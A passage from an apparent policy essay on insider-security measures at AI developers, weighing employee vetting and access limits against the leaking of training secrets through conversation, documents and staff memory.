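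Unlike these limits, vetting may reveal that an employee is in trouble, for example because he owes money to a violent man, so that somebody can help before he looks for a way round the controls. The developer should still cut access first, because it can make the cuts within weeks, without the government, and check in its permission records whether they have worked.

Limits on access are much less effective at protecting training secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these secrets spread through code, documents and conversations, and that people remember them. The experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers could readily exploit human failings, such as an employee saying too much at a conference. Dividing the secrets among separate teams helps, but it slows research when one team needs another's findings. A second approver cannot stop a researcher from describing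 a training method in conversation, so the company has to rely more on declared contacts, conflict-of-interest rules and the discretion of those who know the methods.
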